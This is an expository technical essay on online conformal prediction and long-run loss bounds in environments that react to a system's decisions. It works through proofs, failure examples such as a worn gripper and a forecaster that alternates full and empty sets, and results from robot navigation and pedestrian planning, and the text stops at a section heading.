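# What long-run loss bounds mean when decisions shape future data

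## What a long-run loss bound says and why it survives feedback

A long-run loss bound applies to a system that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly and observes its loss after each one. It guarantees that, for every possible sequence of data, the system's average loss over T rounds is at most a chosen target plus a term that shrinks as T grows. The idea began in statistics as a way to keep the error rate of forecasts near a stated level while the data drift. Researchers have since tried it in simulations of robot navigation, share trading and factory work.

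Systems of this kind often change the data they later receive. For example, a robot that works too fast wears out its gripper, which then drops more items. An environment is reactive if its later inputs or outcomes depend on the system's earlier decisions, and oblivious if they don't. A low average loss is fairly easy to interpret in an oblivious environment. In a reactive one, it can come from good decisions or from an environment that the decisions have made easier to handle, and the bound holds in both cases.

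In each round t, the system receives an input x(t), makes a decision, and then learns an outcome y(t). A loss function turns the decision and outcome into a number ℓ(t) between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst harm). The designer picks a target ε, such as 0.1, and uses a single control parameter λ to set how bold the system's decisions are, with higher values making them bolder. For a robot picking items off a conveyor belt, λ can be the belt's speed and the loss can be the share of grasps that fail. A faster belt brings more items and more failures.

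### From prediction sets to decisions

The bound developed from conformal prediction, a method that puts a prediction set around a model's forecast. This is a set of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one at a stated rate. The set's coverage is the share of rounds in which it contains the true outcome, or the probability that it does. To build the set, the statistician scores how far off the forecast was in past cases that the model did not train on, then includes every outcome whose score would not be unusually bad compared with those scores.

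The justification assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them does not change their joint distribution, as with draws from a well-mixed urn. If 99 past scores and the new one are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. A set of all outcomes whose scores are at most the 90th smallest past score therefore contains the true outcome with probability 0.9.

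Share prices are not exchangeable, since a crisis changes them for months. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption and let the error level move instead. Write α for the target miss rate and α(t) for the level that the method uses in round t. After each round the method applies the rule

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the level and widens the next set; a hit raises the level and narrows it. If α(t) drops below 0, the set becomes the whole range of outcomes and cannot miss. If α(t) rises above 1, the set becomes empty and must miss. These two stops keep α(t) between −γ and 1 + γ, and from that alone it follows that the miss rate over T rounds differs from α by at most (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(γT).

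With α and α(1) at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the values in the paper's stock-market test, this margin is 181/T. The theorem therefore guarantees a miss rate within ten percentage points of the target only after 1,810 trading days, or about seven years. The method did much better in practice. Over two-year windows, its coverage of daily volatility stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. A version with a fixed error level failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 crisis. The paper shows results for four of the twelve stocks tested, chosen because the fixed version visibly failed on them, and reports that the adaptive version performed well on all twelve.

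In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) adjust decisions directly instead of building prediction sets. They call an algorithm that does this a conformal controller. One reason for the change is efficiency. A robot that must keep valid prediction sets around every pedestrian slows down after a bad forecast, even about someone on the far side of the square. The other reason is scope, since a problem like running a conveyor belt has nothing obvious to build a set around. In their assembly line simulation, they ran the controller 1,000 times for 2,000 rounds each, with a target failure rate of 5%. The controller had no information about how failures depended on speed, yet on average it kept to the target and did as well as a comparison method that was given the failure probabilities. However, the belt's speed in each simulated round affects only that round's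 failures.

### The update rule and the proof

The controller's rule has the same form as the adaptive rule for prediction sets:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓ(t)).

The step size is η. If the loss exceeds the target, λ falls and the next decision is more cautious; if the loss is below the target, λ rises. Adding up the changes over rounds 1 to t gives

λ(t+1) = λ(1) + η(tε − ℓ(1) − … − ℓ(t)).

Moving the losses to one side and dividing by ηt gives

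average loss = ε + (λ(1) − λ(t+1))/(ηt).

This identity is exact. If λ ends where it began, the average loss equals the target. The average can exceed the target only if λ ends lower than it started, and can exceed it by a lot only if λ falls far. So we still have to show that λ cannot fall far.

For the proof, we assume that there is a value s of the control parameter λ, called the safe setting, and a number of rounds K, such that whenever λ stays at or below s for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε, whatever the data. We allow K rounds instead of one because a robot cannot always change course in a single step. For convenience, we also assume that λ starts no lower than s − η, though Lekeufack and colleagues show how to remove this assumption.

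When K = 1, the loss is at most ε in any round where λ is at or below s, so the rule does not lower λ in that round. This means λ can fall only from above s, and since each step is at most η, it never drops below s − η.

For larger K, the argument is by contradiction. Suppose λ falls below s − Kη, and let t be the first round in which this happens. Because each step is at most η, λ was below s − (K−1)η one round earlier, below s − (K−2)η two rounds earlier, and so on back to round t − K, when it was below s. (There are K earlier rounds because λ started at s − η or higher.) So λ was below the safe setting in every round from t − K to t − 1. The average loss over those rounds was then at most ε, so the updates cannot have lowered λ overall, and λ(t) is at least λ(t−K). But t was the first round in which λ was below s − Kη, so λ(t−K) was at least s − Kη and therefore greater than λ(t), which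 is a contradiction.

With s − Kη as a floor under λ, the identity becomes the bound, valid from round K on:

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ(1) − s)/η + K)/t.

With ε = 0.1, η = 0.05, K = 1 and a starting λ that is 1 above the safe setting, the bracket is 1/0.05 + 1 = 21, and the bound is 0.1 + 21/t. This gives 0.31 at t = 100, 0.121 at t = 1,000 and 0.1021 at t = 10,000. For the first 23 rounds the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

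Multiplying the bound by t shows that the total loss after t rounds is at most 0.1t + 21. A single run of bad rounds can therefore exceed the target rate by a total of 21, plus the amount by which earlier losses fell below it. Suppose the first 800 rounds pass without any loss. The rule raises λ by 0.005 each round, leaving it 5 above the safe setting. If the environment then changes so that every decision above the safe setting incurs a full loss of 1, λ falls by 0.045 a round, and the system fails completely 112 times in a row before λ reaches the safe setting. At round 912 the average loss is 112/912, or 0.1228, just under the bound of 0.1230.

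A larger step shortens such a run, and with η = 0.5 the remainder shrinks to 3/t, but the decisions vary more from round to round. The bound can't otherwise be tightened much. For prediction sets, Gibbs and Candès argue that their version is roughly as tight as possible without knowing how good the starting value is.

### Why feedback leaves the inequality standing

None of these steps uses a probability. The proof adds up the losses that occurred, each between 0 and 1, without assuming anything about how they arose. An environment that reacts to the system still produces one particular sequence of inputs and outcomes, and the inequality holds for every sequence. Lekeufack and colleagues express this by stating their theorem for any realization of the data. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) builds the reaction into its set-up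 by letting an adversary choose each example based on the learner's earlier decisions. The controller's bound holds even when the outcome depends on the decision made in the same round, provided the safe setting is still safe in that case, because the rule uses the loss only after it has occurred.

The rule does need to observe the loss in every round. When feedback arrives late and the system can track only a limited number of open cases, it never observes some of the losses. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this problem by choosing both the prediction sets and which rounds to track.

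Unlike a long-run loss bound, a guarantee that relies on exchangeability can fail under feedback. If a model trained on Monday's data decides what to measure on Tuesday, Tuesday's inputs depend on Monday's results, so swapping the two days would change the joint distribution of the data. One form of this is called "feedback covariate shift", in which a model trained on earlier data changes the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and outcome stays fixed. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that a system that updates every round causes this shift every round, which makes its observations dependent and generally not exchangeable. The rank argument then no longer applies, because it requires exchangeability.

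*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers one repair. It starts from a policy already known to be safe, where a policy is a rule that turns observations into decisions or into probabilities over decisions. It then caps how much more often a new policy may take any given action than the safe one does. If the cap is 3, an action that the safe policy takes 1% of the time may rise to at most about 3%. Data gathered under the safe policy determine the cap, which limits the expected loss when the new policy goes into use. The method works because each policy's action probabilities are known exactly, even though the world's response to those actions is not. But the world must respond to a given action as it did before, a condition the long-run bound does not require. A gripper that wears out under the new policy would violate this condition.

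The long-run bound applies more broadly, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) classes it as weaker because coverage holds only on average over the stream. With exchangeable data, a forecaster has a 90% chance of being right on any given day, whereas with the long-run bound alone it may be wrong on the first Tuesday of every month, as long as it is right often enough on other days.

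Enforcing a long-run bound also has a drawback when the data turn out to be independent draws from a single distribution. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) compare the two kinds of guarantee in this setting in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. Given the past, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction at round 100 is within about 0.06 of the target on average, and the gap keeps shrinking. The adaptive rule with a constant step never settles, because every observation moves its threshold up or down by at least a fixed amount. This is partly unavoidable. Gui and colleagues prove that any method that forces the long-run miss rate towards its target faster than 1/√T must keep departing from the ideal prediction set, even if it knows the distribution. Their result applies to the constant-step rule, whose remainder shrinks like 1/T.

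### The assumption that feedback can break

The floor under λ depends on the safe setting, and whether one exists depends on the environment. Prediction sets always have one, because the set of all outcomes is always available and always contains the true outcome, though it is uninformative. For other decisions, Lekeufack and colleagues say that nothing guarantees a safe option and that the designer must know the domain.

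Their formal definition has a gap here. It requires only that if λ stays at or below s from round 1 to round K, the average loss over those rounds is low. The proof, however, applies this condition to the K rounds before t, for any t. A safe choice at the start does not show that one will exist later, because their framework lets the available decisions change from round to round. For example, a robot's feasible paths at noon depend on where it drove in the morning. The theorem therefore needs the condition to hold on every block of K rounds.

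The conveyor belt shows what can happen otherwise. As before, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05. λ starts at 1, and any value at or below 0 means the slowest speed, which serves as the safe setting. While the gripper is sound, it drops nothing, so the loss is 0 and the rule raises λ by 0.005 a round. λ reaches 2 at round 201. At that speed the gripper bends, and there is no spare, so from then on the robot drops half the items at every speed, including the slowest. The rule now lowers λ by 0.02 a round, but the loss stays the same. At round 1,000 the average loss is 0.4, whereas the bound would have been 0.121, and the average keeps rising towards 0.5.

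The identity still holds here, since λ has fallen from 1 to −14 and 0.1 + 15/50 is 0.4, but λ no longer has a lower bound. If the gripper starts undamaged, any opening run of rounds at the slowest speed has a loss of 0, so the belt meets a definition that covers only those rounds. A stricter reading would also count rounds with a bent gripper among the sequences possible at the outset. The belt then fails the definition immediately, and the theorem never applies to it. On either reading, the designer has to know that no sequence of decisions leads to a state without a safe option. In this example, low losses led to such a state, because the rule responds to 200 faultless rounds by running the belt faster.

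Engineers can sometimes establish a safe setting. In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, Huriot and Sibai (2024) use a controller of this type to steer a robot among other moving agents, with λ loosening or tightening a collision-avoidance constraint. They show that if the errors in the predicted movements are bounded, a strict enough constraint brings the loss below any chosen level in a single round (K = 1), and the argument works in any round. But they must also assume that some motion satisfies the tightened constraint, an assumption that failed at some moments in one of their test scenes when the step size was above 1. They also state that the method does not guarantee that the robot avoids collisions, because it bounds an average gap between the constraint in use and the true one.

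An adaptive rule can also react too slowly. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, study systems in which each action helps set the next state. They warn that a run of severe violations can change the state faster than the rule can adjust, because a rule that counts only misses takes the same step after a slight violation as after a catastrophic one. Their version takes a larger step after a higher-cost violation. In their experiments, this lowered both the frequency and the average cost of violations compared with the standard rule. Reacting faster helps while the system can still return to a safe state, but it would not have repaired the bent gripper.

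### Realized and counterfactual loss

Even where a safe setting exists on every block, the bound covers only the realized loss, which is the loss the system incurred on the data that arrived. It does not cover the counterfactual loss of another policy, which is the loss that policy would have incurred on the different data its own decisions would have produced. Lekeufack and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee covers the realized average. Comparing the system with other policies requires a separate theorem and, in a reactive environment, a decision about what to hold fixed.

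Replaying recorded cases under a different policy does not always show what would have happened under that policy. Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a batch version of their method, which sets λ once from a set of past cases. It calculates the loss that each candidate value would have produced on each case. Under exchangeability, and if losses never fall as λ rises, the chosen value keeps the expected loss on the next case at or below the target. This replay gives the right answer in an oblivious environment, where the cases would have been the same under any policy, but not necessarily in a reactive one, where the policy in use influenced the recorded cases.

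Suppose a belt runs fast, wears its gripper down without breaking it, and settles at a realized loss of 0.10, which is the target. An engineer replays the records at the slow speed and finds that a worn gripper would have dropped 5% of the items. If the belt had run slowly from the first day, the gripper would have stayed in good condition and dropped 2%. The bound limits the realized loss of 0.10, and it would hold whether the slow belt would have dropped 1% of the items or 30%.

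## A forecaster that meets its target while saying nothing

Suppose a forecaster must give prediction sets for tomorrow's temperature with 90% coverage. For nine days it outputs every possible temperature, on the tenth it outputs the empty set, and then it repeats the cycle. The full sets always contain the true temperature and the empty set never does, so coverage over each cycle is exactly 90% in any climate, even though the sets give no information about the weather. After T days, the number of misses is within 0.9 of T/10, so the miss rate is within 0.9/T of the target. The adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès, with the settings from their stock-market test, guarantees only 181/T, so the alternating forecaster's bound is about 200 times tighter.

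A guarantee is vacuous if a system can meet it without doing the task it was meant to certify. Feedback plays no part in this example, because the weather is an oblivious environment, one that forecasts don't affect. The bound is vacuous because it applies only to the average, so certain coverage on nine days makes up for a certain miss on the tenth. A one-sided bound, which only caps the miss rate, is even easier to meet. Srinivas (2025) notes in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* that a predictor can achieve coverage by always outputting the whole range. A two-sided bound, which requires the miss rate to approach 10%, excludes that predictor but allows the alternating one. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) call the alternating strategy "cheating" in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*.

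### How close practical methods come to it

The adaptive rule can turn into the alternating forecaster, which nobody would deploy on purpose. Bastani and colleagues ran the rule on 5,283 forecast-error scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5. Every score was higher than all the earlier ones, so any set built from past scores missed. Only the full set could contain the outcome, and the rule outputs the full set when its error level drops below 0. With a target miss rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Each miss therefore leads to about nine full sets before the rule tries a narrower one, which misses again.

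If the scores are distances between forecast and outcome, the full interval has a width of 2 and the narrower ones average about 0.5, so this cycle should give an average width near 1.85. Bastani and colleagues report 1.839, compared with 0.526 for their own method on the same sequence. The rising order was artificial, however. On the chipmaker AMD's share-price volatility, in its true time order, the adaptive rule came slightly closer to the coverage target than their method, though its thresholds fluctuated more.

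On real data, too, some of a forecaster's intervals can be uninformative. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) compared several methods on American Express's share price from 2008 to 2018, with a coverage target of 95%. A later version of the adaptive rule, which tunes its own step size, reached 95.6%, but its intervals were infinitely wide on at least 10% of days. Most of its intervals were still informative, since its median width was 12.6, compared with 13.8 for a competitor tuned in hindsight. Their proposed method produced no infinite intervals and had coverage of 93.2%.

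Choosing a method by its guarantee makes the problem worse. One common variant adjusts the half-width of the interval directly. For a 90% target, it adds 0.9η after a miss and subtracts 0.1η after a hit, and its bound on the coverage error tightens as the step size η grows. Liu and colleagues point out that a very large η makes the method cycle through uninformative intervals. Starting from a half-width of 0, a miss raises it to 0.9η and nine hits bring it back to 0. If η is more than ten times the largest possible forecast error, those nine intervals always contain the outcome. A designer who picked η to get the tightest bound would get something very close to the alternating forecaster.

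### Disagreement with an ideal forecaster

Gui and colleagues quantify this problem for data drawn independently from one distribution. They compare a forecaster with an ideal one that knows the distribution and, given the past, covers each outcome with probability exactly 1 − α. They count a disagreement whenever the outcome falls inside one forecaster's set but outside the other's. With α = 0.1, the alternating forecaster disagrees with the ideal in 10% of the rounds where it gives the full set and 90% of the rounds where it gives the empty set. Since it gives nine full sets and one empty set every ten rounds, it averages 1.8 disagreements per ten rounds, or 0.18T in total. A forecaster whose misses were random and unrelated to the data would have the same total. For ordinary conformal prediction, the total grows only like √T because its estimate of the right threshold keeps improving.

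They then require, for every T and every data sequence, that

|miss rate over T rounds − α| ≤ κT^(−β),

where κ is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by T shows that the number of misses must stay within κT^(1−β) of αT. At β = 1/2 this margin grows like √T, and at β = 1 it is fixed. The alternating forecaster and the adaptive rule with a constant step both satisfy the constraint at β = 1, for a suitable κ.

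The lowest disagreement that any method can guarantee under this constraint grows like T^max(1/2, β). The √T part comes from having to learn an unknown distribution. The constraint adds further disagreement because even the ideal forecaster's miss count fluctuates. Its misses are independent with probability 0.1, so over n rounds their number typically differs from 0.1n by about 0.3√n.

Suppose β = 1 and κ = 1. The constrained forecaster's miss count must stay within 1 of its target, so over any block of 400 rounds it can differ from 40 by at most 2. The ideal forecaster's count differs from 40 by about 4.8 on average, so the two must disagree at least 2.8 times per block on average. Because the block length does not depend on T, the total is at least 0.007T, even if the constrained forecaster knows the distribution. For β between 1/2 and 1, the allowed margin widens with T, so the same argument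 needs longer blocks and gives T^β. For β below 1/2, the margin grows faster than the random variation in the ideal forecaster's count, and the only remaining loss comes from having to learn the distribution.

The adaptive rule does worse than it has to. If its steps shrink in proportion to t^(−(1−β)), it satisfies the constraint for that β, but its disagreement grows like T^((1+β)/2), provided the density of the scores is bounded and stays above zero. This happens because the threshold fluctuates around the correct value by roughly the square root of the step size. At β = 1/2 and a million rounds, the rule's rate gives about 31,600 and the achievable rate about 1,000, ignoring constants.

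Gui and colleagues reach the lower rate by running ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the constraint requires. If one more miss would break the upper limit, the method outputs the full set, and if one more hit would break the lower limit, it outputs the empty set. In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 rounds each, this method accumulated less disagreement than the adaptive rule at β = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

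At the tightest setting, though, the fix also produces mostly uninformative sets. With α = 0.1, β = 1 and κ = 1/2, the rule keeps the conformal set in only one round out of ten and forces a full or empty set in the other nine. Setting β to 1/2 avoids this and still holds the miss rate within half a percentage point of the target at round 10,000.

A strict limit on one side only increases set size much less. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Mingrui Liu, 2026) requires that misses never exceed a fraction α of the rounds so far. At α = 0.1, the first nine sets must include every possible outcome, but afterwards a method can save unused misses for later rounds. Under some conditions on how set size varies with coverage, the best method's expected total excess in set size over T rounds, compared with an ideal forecaster, grows no faster than order T^(1/3),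 so the excess per round shrinks towards zero. In a test on California house prices, the plain adaptive rule broke the limit in every run, by up to 12 misses. Outputting the full set whenever another miss would break the limit removed every violation and lengthened the average interval by 2.9% with one prediction model and 4.1% with another.

Both constraints hold on every data sequence, including those where forecasts affect later data. The results on disagreement and set size assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. With feedback, there may be no such distribution for an ideal forecaster to know, and these results then don't limit how often the full set appears. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) note in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that long-run coverage does not rule out vacuous solutions, so they instead minimize the error in each round's coverage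 given the past. Their results don't carry over to feedback either, because they assume independent observations, though the distribution may drift.

### Coverage within groups and thresholds

Another response is to require coverage on many subsets of rounds at once. Bastani and colleagues group rounds by the score threshold the forecaster used, after slight rounding, and require coverage near 90% in each group. The alternating forecaster fails this test because it covers 100% of outcomes at its high threshold and none at its low one.

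They also require coverage within each group on a list the designer supplies. The groups may overlap, as age and income groups do. This excludes a forecaster that always covers nine-tenths of the population and never covers the rest, and one that is wrong on the first Tuesday of every month, provided the designer listed first Tuesdays as a group. Group coverage alone is not enough, because the alternating forecaster could run a separate cycle for each of several non-overlapping groups. The combined requirement is called multivalid coverage.

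Their algorithm sorts thresholds into buckets and keeps a tally of over- or under-coverage for each group and bucket. For each new input, it combines the tallies of the groups the input belongs to. If every bucket has covered too much, it picks the lowest threshold, and if every bucket has covered too little, it picks the highest. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring buckets with opposite errors and chooses at random between two thresholds, one just on each side of their boundary. These thresholds are so close that they almost always both cover the outcome or both miss it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the expected effects on the two buckets' errors cancel.

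The proof holds even when the environment reacts to earlier decisions, since an adversary may choose each round's distribution of inputs and outcomes after seeing all the previous thresholds. But the result is more limited than the plain bound. The guarantee holds only in expectation over the random choices, and the scores must not cluster around a single value, because two nearly equal thresholds there could give different results. The outcome also must not depend on the threshold drawn in the same round. This condition can fail when people respond to the forecast, and forecasts of such events can be calibrated yet uninformative, as a later section explains.

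Prediction sets can have multivalid coverage and still be uninformative if the score is uninformative. Suppose the score is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independent of the outcome. A constant threshold of 0.9 then produces the full set nine times out of ten and the empty set otherwise, which gives the correct 90% coverage at the only threshold used.

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends the simple adaptive rule to groups. Each group has a weight, and the threshold for an input is the sum of the weights of the groups it belongs to. Each hit or miss changes only those weights. Adding up the updates bounds each group's coverage error, much as in the proof for a single threshold. The bound therefore holds for any scores between 0 and 1, even if they depend on the current decision. But it does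 not require coverage at each threshold, so it does not rule out sets that alternate between very wide and very narrow.

### Coverage and regret

Regret is the difference between a forecaster's total loss and the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A method has no regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds T, goes to zero or below as T grows. The usual loss for prediction sets is the pinball loss. With a 90% target, it is 0.9 times the distance between the threshold and the score when the threshold is too low, and 0.1 times that distance when it is too high, so the best fixed threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores.

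This excludes the alternating forecaster on ordinary data. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forecaster uses thresholds of 1 and 0 for its full and empty sets, its average pinball loss is 0.09, compared with 0.045 for a fixed threshold of 0.9.

Low regret does not guarantee coverage, though. Ramalingam and colleagues give an example with a 50% target in which the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1 and the forecaster's thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. The threshold is always 0.1 too low, so the forecaster loses 0.05 a round, compared with 0.125 for the best fixed threshold. It therefore has no regret, but its prediction sets never contain the outcome. If the draws are independent and there is no input to condition on, no regret does imply coverage under a mild smoothness condition. The same failure can occur even with independent draws once the threshold can depend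 on an input.

Swap regret, a stronger notion, closes this gap. For each threshold the forecaster used, it measures how much loss a single replacement would have saved over the rounds with that threshold. In the example, replacing every 0.4 with 0.5 and every 0.9 with 1 would have eliminated the loss. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, if the scores are spread out smoothly enough, low swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage at each threshold. Low swap regret within every group is likewise equivalent to multivalid coverage. Low swap regret therefore rules out both the alternating forecaster and the one that always just misses.

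Liu and colleagues get overall coverage without the smoothness condition by using linearized regret, which replaces each round's loss with a straight line that has the same slope as the loss at the chosen threshold. After every miss, a higher threshold would have reduced this linear loss, so a forecaster that always misses cannot keep its linearized regret low. Their theorem applies to any online algorithm and any data sequence, but the resulting bounds assume that scores grow no faster than some power of t.

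The equivalence for swap regret depends only on the recorded thresholds and scores, so it holds whether or not the environment reacted to the forecaster. But every form of regret here tests alternative thresholds on those same recorded scores. Srinivas also uses the recorded scores when requiring that the average set be nearly as small as the best fixed interval in hindsight. Such comparisons can miss how much better narrower intervals would have done if the forecaster had used them from the start, as with the replayed records of the worn gripper.

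## A robot crossing a crowd that cannot react, and a car facing a pedestrian who can

Lekeufack and colleagues also tested their controller by adding a simulated robot to one video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead footage of pedestrians. The robot had to cross a crowded junction to reach a fixed goal without hitting anyone, while keeping an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

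At each step, the robot forecasts where nearby people will walk. It then picks the lowest-cost spline, or smooth curve, from those a car-like vehicle could follow. The cost is the sum of the robot's distances from the goal along the curve, minus λ times its distance from the nearest forecast person. When λ is 0, people have no influence on the route. A higher λ makes the robot more cautious, which is the opposite of its effect in the conveyor belt example.

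After each step the rule changes λ by η(2 − d), where d is the robot's distance from the nearest actual person.

Lekeufack and colleagues compared this controller with an aggressive planner, which kept λ at 0, and a conservative one, which kept it at a cautious value. They also compared it with a planner that used the adaptive rule to put prediction sets around people and then steered around the sets. Every planner had the same start, goal and crowd.

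| Planner | Step size | Time to goal (s) | Collision | Smallest distance (m) | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | none | 8.6 | yes | 0.16 | 4.06 |
| Adaptive prediction sets | 0 | 27.2 | yes | 0.08 | 5.20 |
| Adaptive prediction sets | 0.01 | 26.7 | yes | 0.80 | 4.58 |
| Adaptive prediction sets | 0.1 | 24.7 | yes | 0.79 | 4.77 |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 | yes | 0.61 | 3.30 |
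| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 | no | 1.14 | 3.79 |
| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 | no | 1.12 | 3.99 |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 | no | 1.27 | 3.60 |
| Conservative | none | never arrived | no | 2.27 | 6.29 |

At its three larger step sizes, the controller reached the goal without a collision and took 30% to 35% less time than the fastest planner that used prediction sets. The conservative planner hit nobody, but it got stuck far from the crowd and never reached the goal.

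### What an average distance leaves out

All nine runs met the 2-metre target, but five included a collision. The aggressive planner came within 16 centimetres of someone, yet its average distance was higher than in any of the controller's three safe runs. The controller also collided at its lowest step size, despite meeting the target comfortably. The average doesn't separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones, but the smallest distance does. It was 0.80 metres or less in every run with a collision and at least 1.12 metres in every run without one.

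In an average, distance at one moment offsets closeness at another, just as the alternating forecaster's full sets offset its empty ones. A robot that spent half its trip touching someone and half 4 metres from the nearest person would average 2 metres. The aggressive planner was more than 2.4 metres from the nearest person for at least three-quarters of its trip, so a brief collision hardly affected its average.

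A different loss would help somewhat. If the loss were 1 whenever someone was within a metre of the robot and 0 otherwise, time spent far away could offset time spent too close only by lowering the share of time that was too close. The controller's unsafe run would then look bad, because it spent 5% of its 20 seconds within 0.87 metres of someone. But even a target of 1% would allow the robot to spend 0.2 seconds of a 20-second trip within a metre of someone, which is enough for a collision.

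The theorem also does not explain why the larger step sizes worked. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute the collision at the lowest step size to slow adaptation, since the weight on avoiding people was still too low when the robot met the crowd. This is plausible, but the bound holds for every step size, so a designer would have to find a safe one by trial. Three safe runs past the same people in one video are weak evidence that those step sizes would work elsewhere.

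### Recorded people and people who react

The people in the video walk the same paths whatever the robot does, so the crowd is an oblivious environment, even though the robot's own position carries over from one step to the next. This makes the comparison between planners fair, since they all faced the same pedestrians, but it leaves out the feedback a robot would meet in a real crowd.

Lekeufack and colleagues report that the planner with prediction sets sometimes made its sets so large that no path avoided them. The robot then had to stand still, and recorded pedestrians sometimes walked into it. Living pedestrians would usually step around a stationary robot, so the test probably overstates the danger of stopping. It could also understate other dangers, because a living pedestrian might dodge one robot and step into the path of another, or freeze in front of a robot that had predicted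 they would keep walking.

Reactions can also make the average easier to meet. Suppose people back away whenever the robot comes within 3 metres, so that the nearest person is always 3 metres away. The rule then lowers λ by η at every step, and the robot gives less and less weight to avoiding people. Its average distance stays above the target because people move out of its way. A robot that forced its way through this crowd would have the same realized loss as one that kept its distance.

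The long-run bound would cover such a crowd as long as a safe setting existed throughout. The conservative planner's value of λ might not be one. That planner never came closer than 2.27 metres to anyone in the video, but it stayed away from the crowd from the start. A robot that switched to the same value in the middle of the crowd might be unable to get out, and someone who kept walking up to it could hold the distance below 2 metres indefinitely.

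### A margin that changes what it measures

When a car crosses a pedestrian's path, an engineer would rather have a guarantee for each crossing than an average over many. Conformal prediction offers such a guarantee when the pedestrian doesn't react to the car. The engineer uses recorded crossings to pick a radius such that at least 90% of pedestrians stayed within that distance of their predicted paths. The car then plans a route that avoids a tube of that radius around the predicted path.

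With a pedestrian who reacts, this procedure becomes circular. The radius determines the car's plan, the plan affects where the pedestrian walks, and the pedestrian's movements determine the radius. Suppose the car starts with a radius of 2 metres. It passes so far away that pedestrians hardly notice, and 90% of them stay within 0.5 metres of their predicted paths. The engineer then cuts the radius to 0.5 metres. The car passes close by, and pedestrians swerve by a metre or more, which takes them outside the new radius. The recorded crossings and the next ones are not exchangeable, because the car drove differently in each.

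*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by limiting how much a change of plan can alter the pedestrian's path. The car operates in episodes, and in each one it repeats a fixed plan, a sequence of control commands that it doesn't revise while driving. The engineer updates the radius only between episodes. One round of the procedure goes as follows.

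1. **Deploy.** The car drives the current plan many times, 1,000 in the pedestrian simulation, and records where the pedestrian went each time.
2. **Calibrate.** Each run gets a score, which is the largest distance at any moment between the pedestrian's actual and predicted positions. From these scores the engineer takes a radius q that is large enough for the current plan.
3. **Bound the reaction.** A constant β limits how far the pedestrian's path can move for each unit of change in the car's commands.
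4. **Widen.** The new radius is q plus the largest movement that the change of plan could cause. The car plans a new route around the wider tube, and the next episode begins.

The calibration in step 2 is slightly stricter than taking the 90th percentile. With 1,000 runs, it uses the 939th smallest score instead of the 900th. This margin allows for an unrepresentative sample, so that the radius is large enough with probability at least 95% over the choice of runs.

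Widening the tube by M is enough because of the triangle inequality. If a new plan always keeps the pedestrian within M of where they would have been under the old plan, their largest distance from the predicted path grows by at most M. A tube of radius q + M therefore contains the pedestrian under the new plan at least as often as a tube of radius q did under the old one.

### Solving for the new radius

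Step 4 has a circularity of its own, since the amount of widening depends on the new plan and the new plan depends on the widened radius. Write r for the current radius and r′ for the next one. The requirement is

r′ ≥ q + β × (change in the plan when the radius goes from r to r′).

A computer can search for the smallest r′ that satisfies this. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also give a formula, which needs a second constant L for how much the plan changes per metre of radius. The product κ = βL is the distance that the pedestrian could move for each metre of change in the radius, and the requirement becomes

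r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ) when q is at most r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) when q is larger. For example, if the current radius r is 2 metres, the calibrated radius q is 1 metre and κ is 0.25, the next radius is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 metres. The radius shrinks by 0.8 metres, which could move the pedestrian by up to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 metres. The next radius is larger than q by the same 0.2 metres, so it allows for that movement.

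When the radius has to grow, κ must be below 1. If κ were 1.5, every metre added to the radius could move the pedestrian another 1.5 metres, and the margin would never catch up.

The convergence guarantee needs a stricter condition. Suppose some radius r* is self-consistent, meaning that if the car uses r*, calibrating on the resulting pedestrian movements gives r* again. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. At κ = 0.25 the factor is 2/3, so after five rounds at most about 13% of the initial distance remains. For κ between 1/3 and 1, each episode still has its safety guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that the radius settles.

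### How much the method must know about the pedestrian

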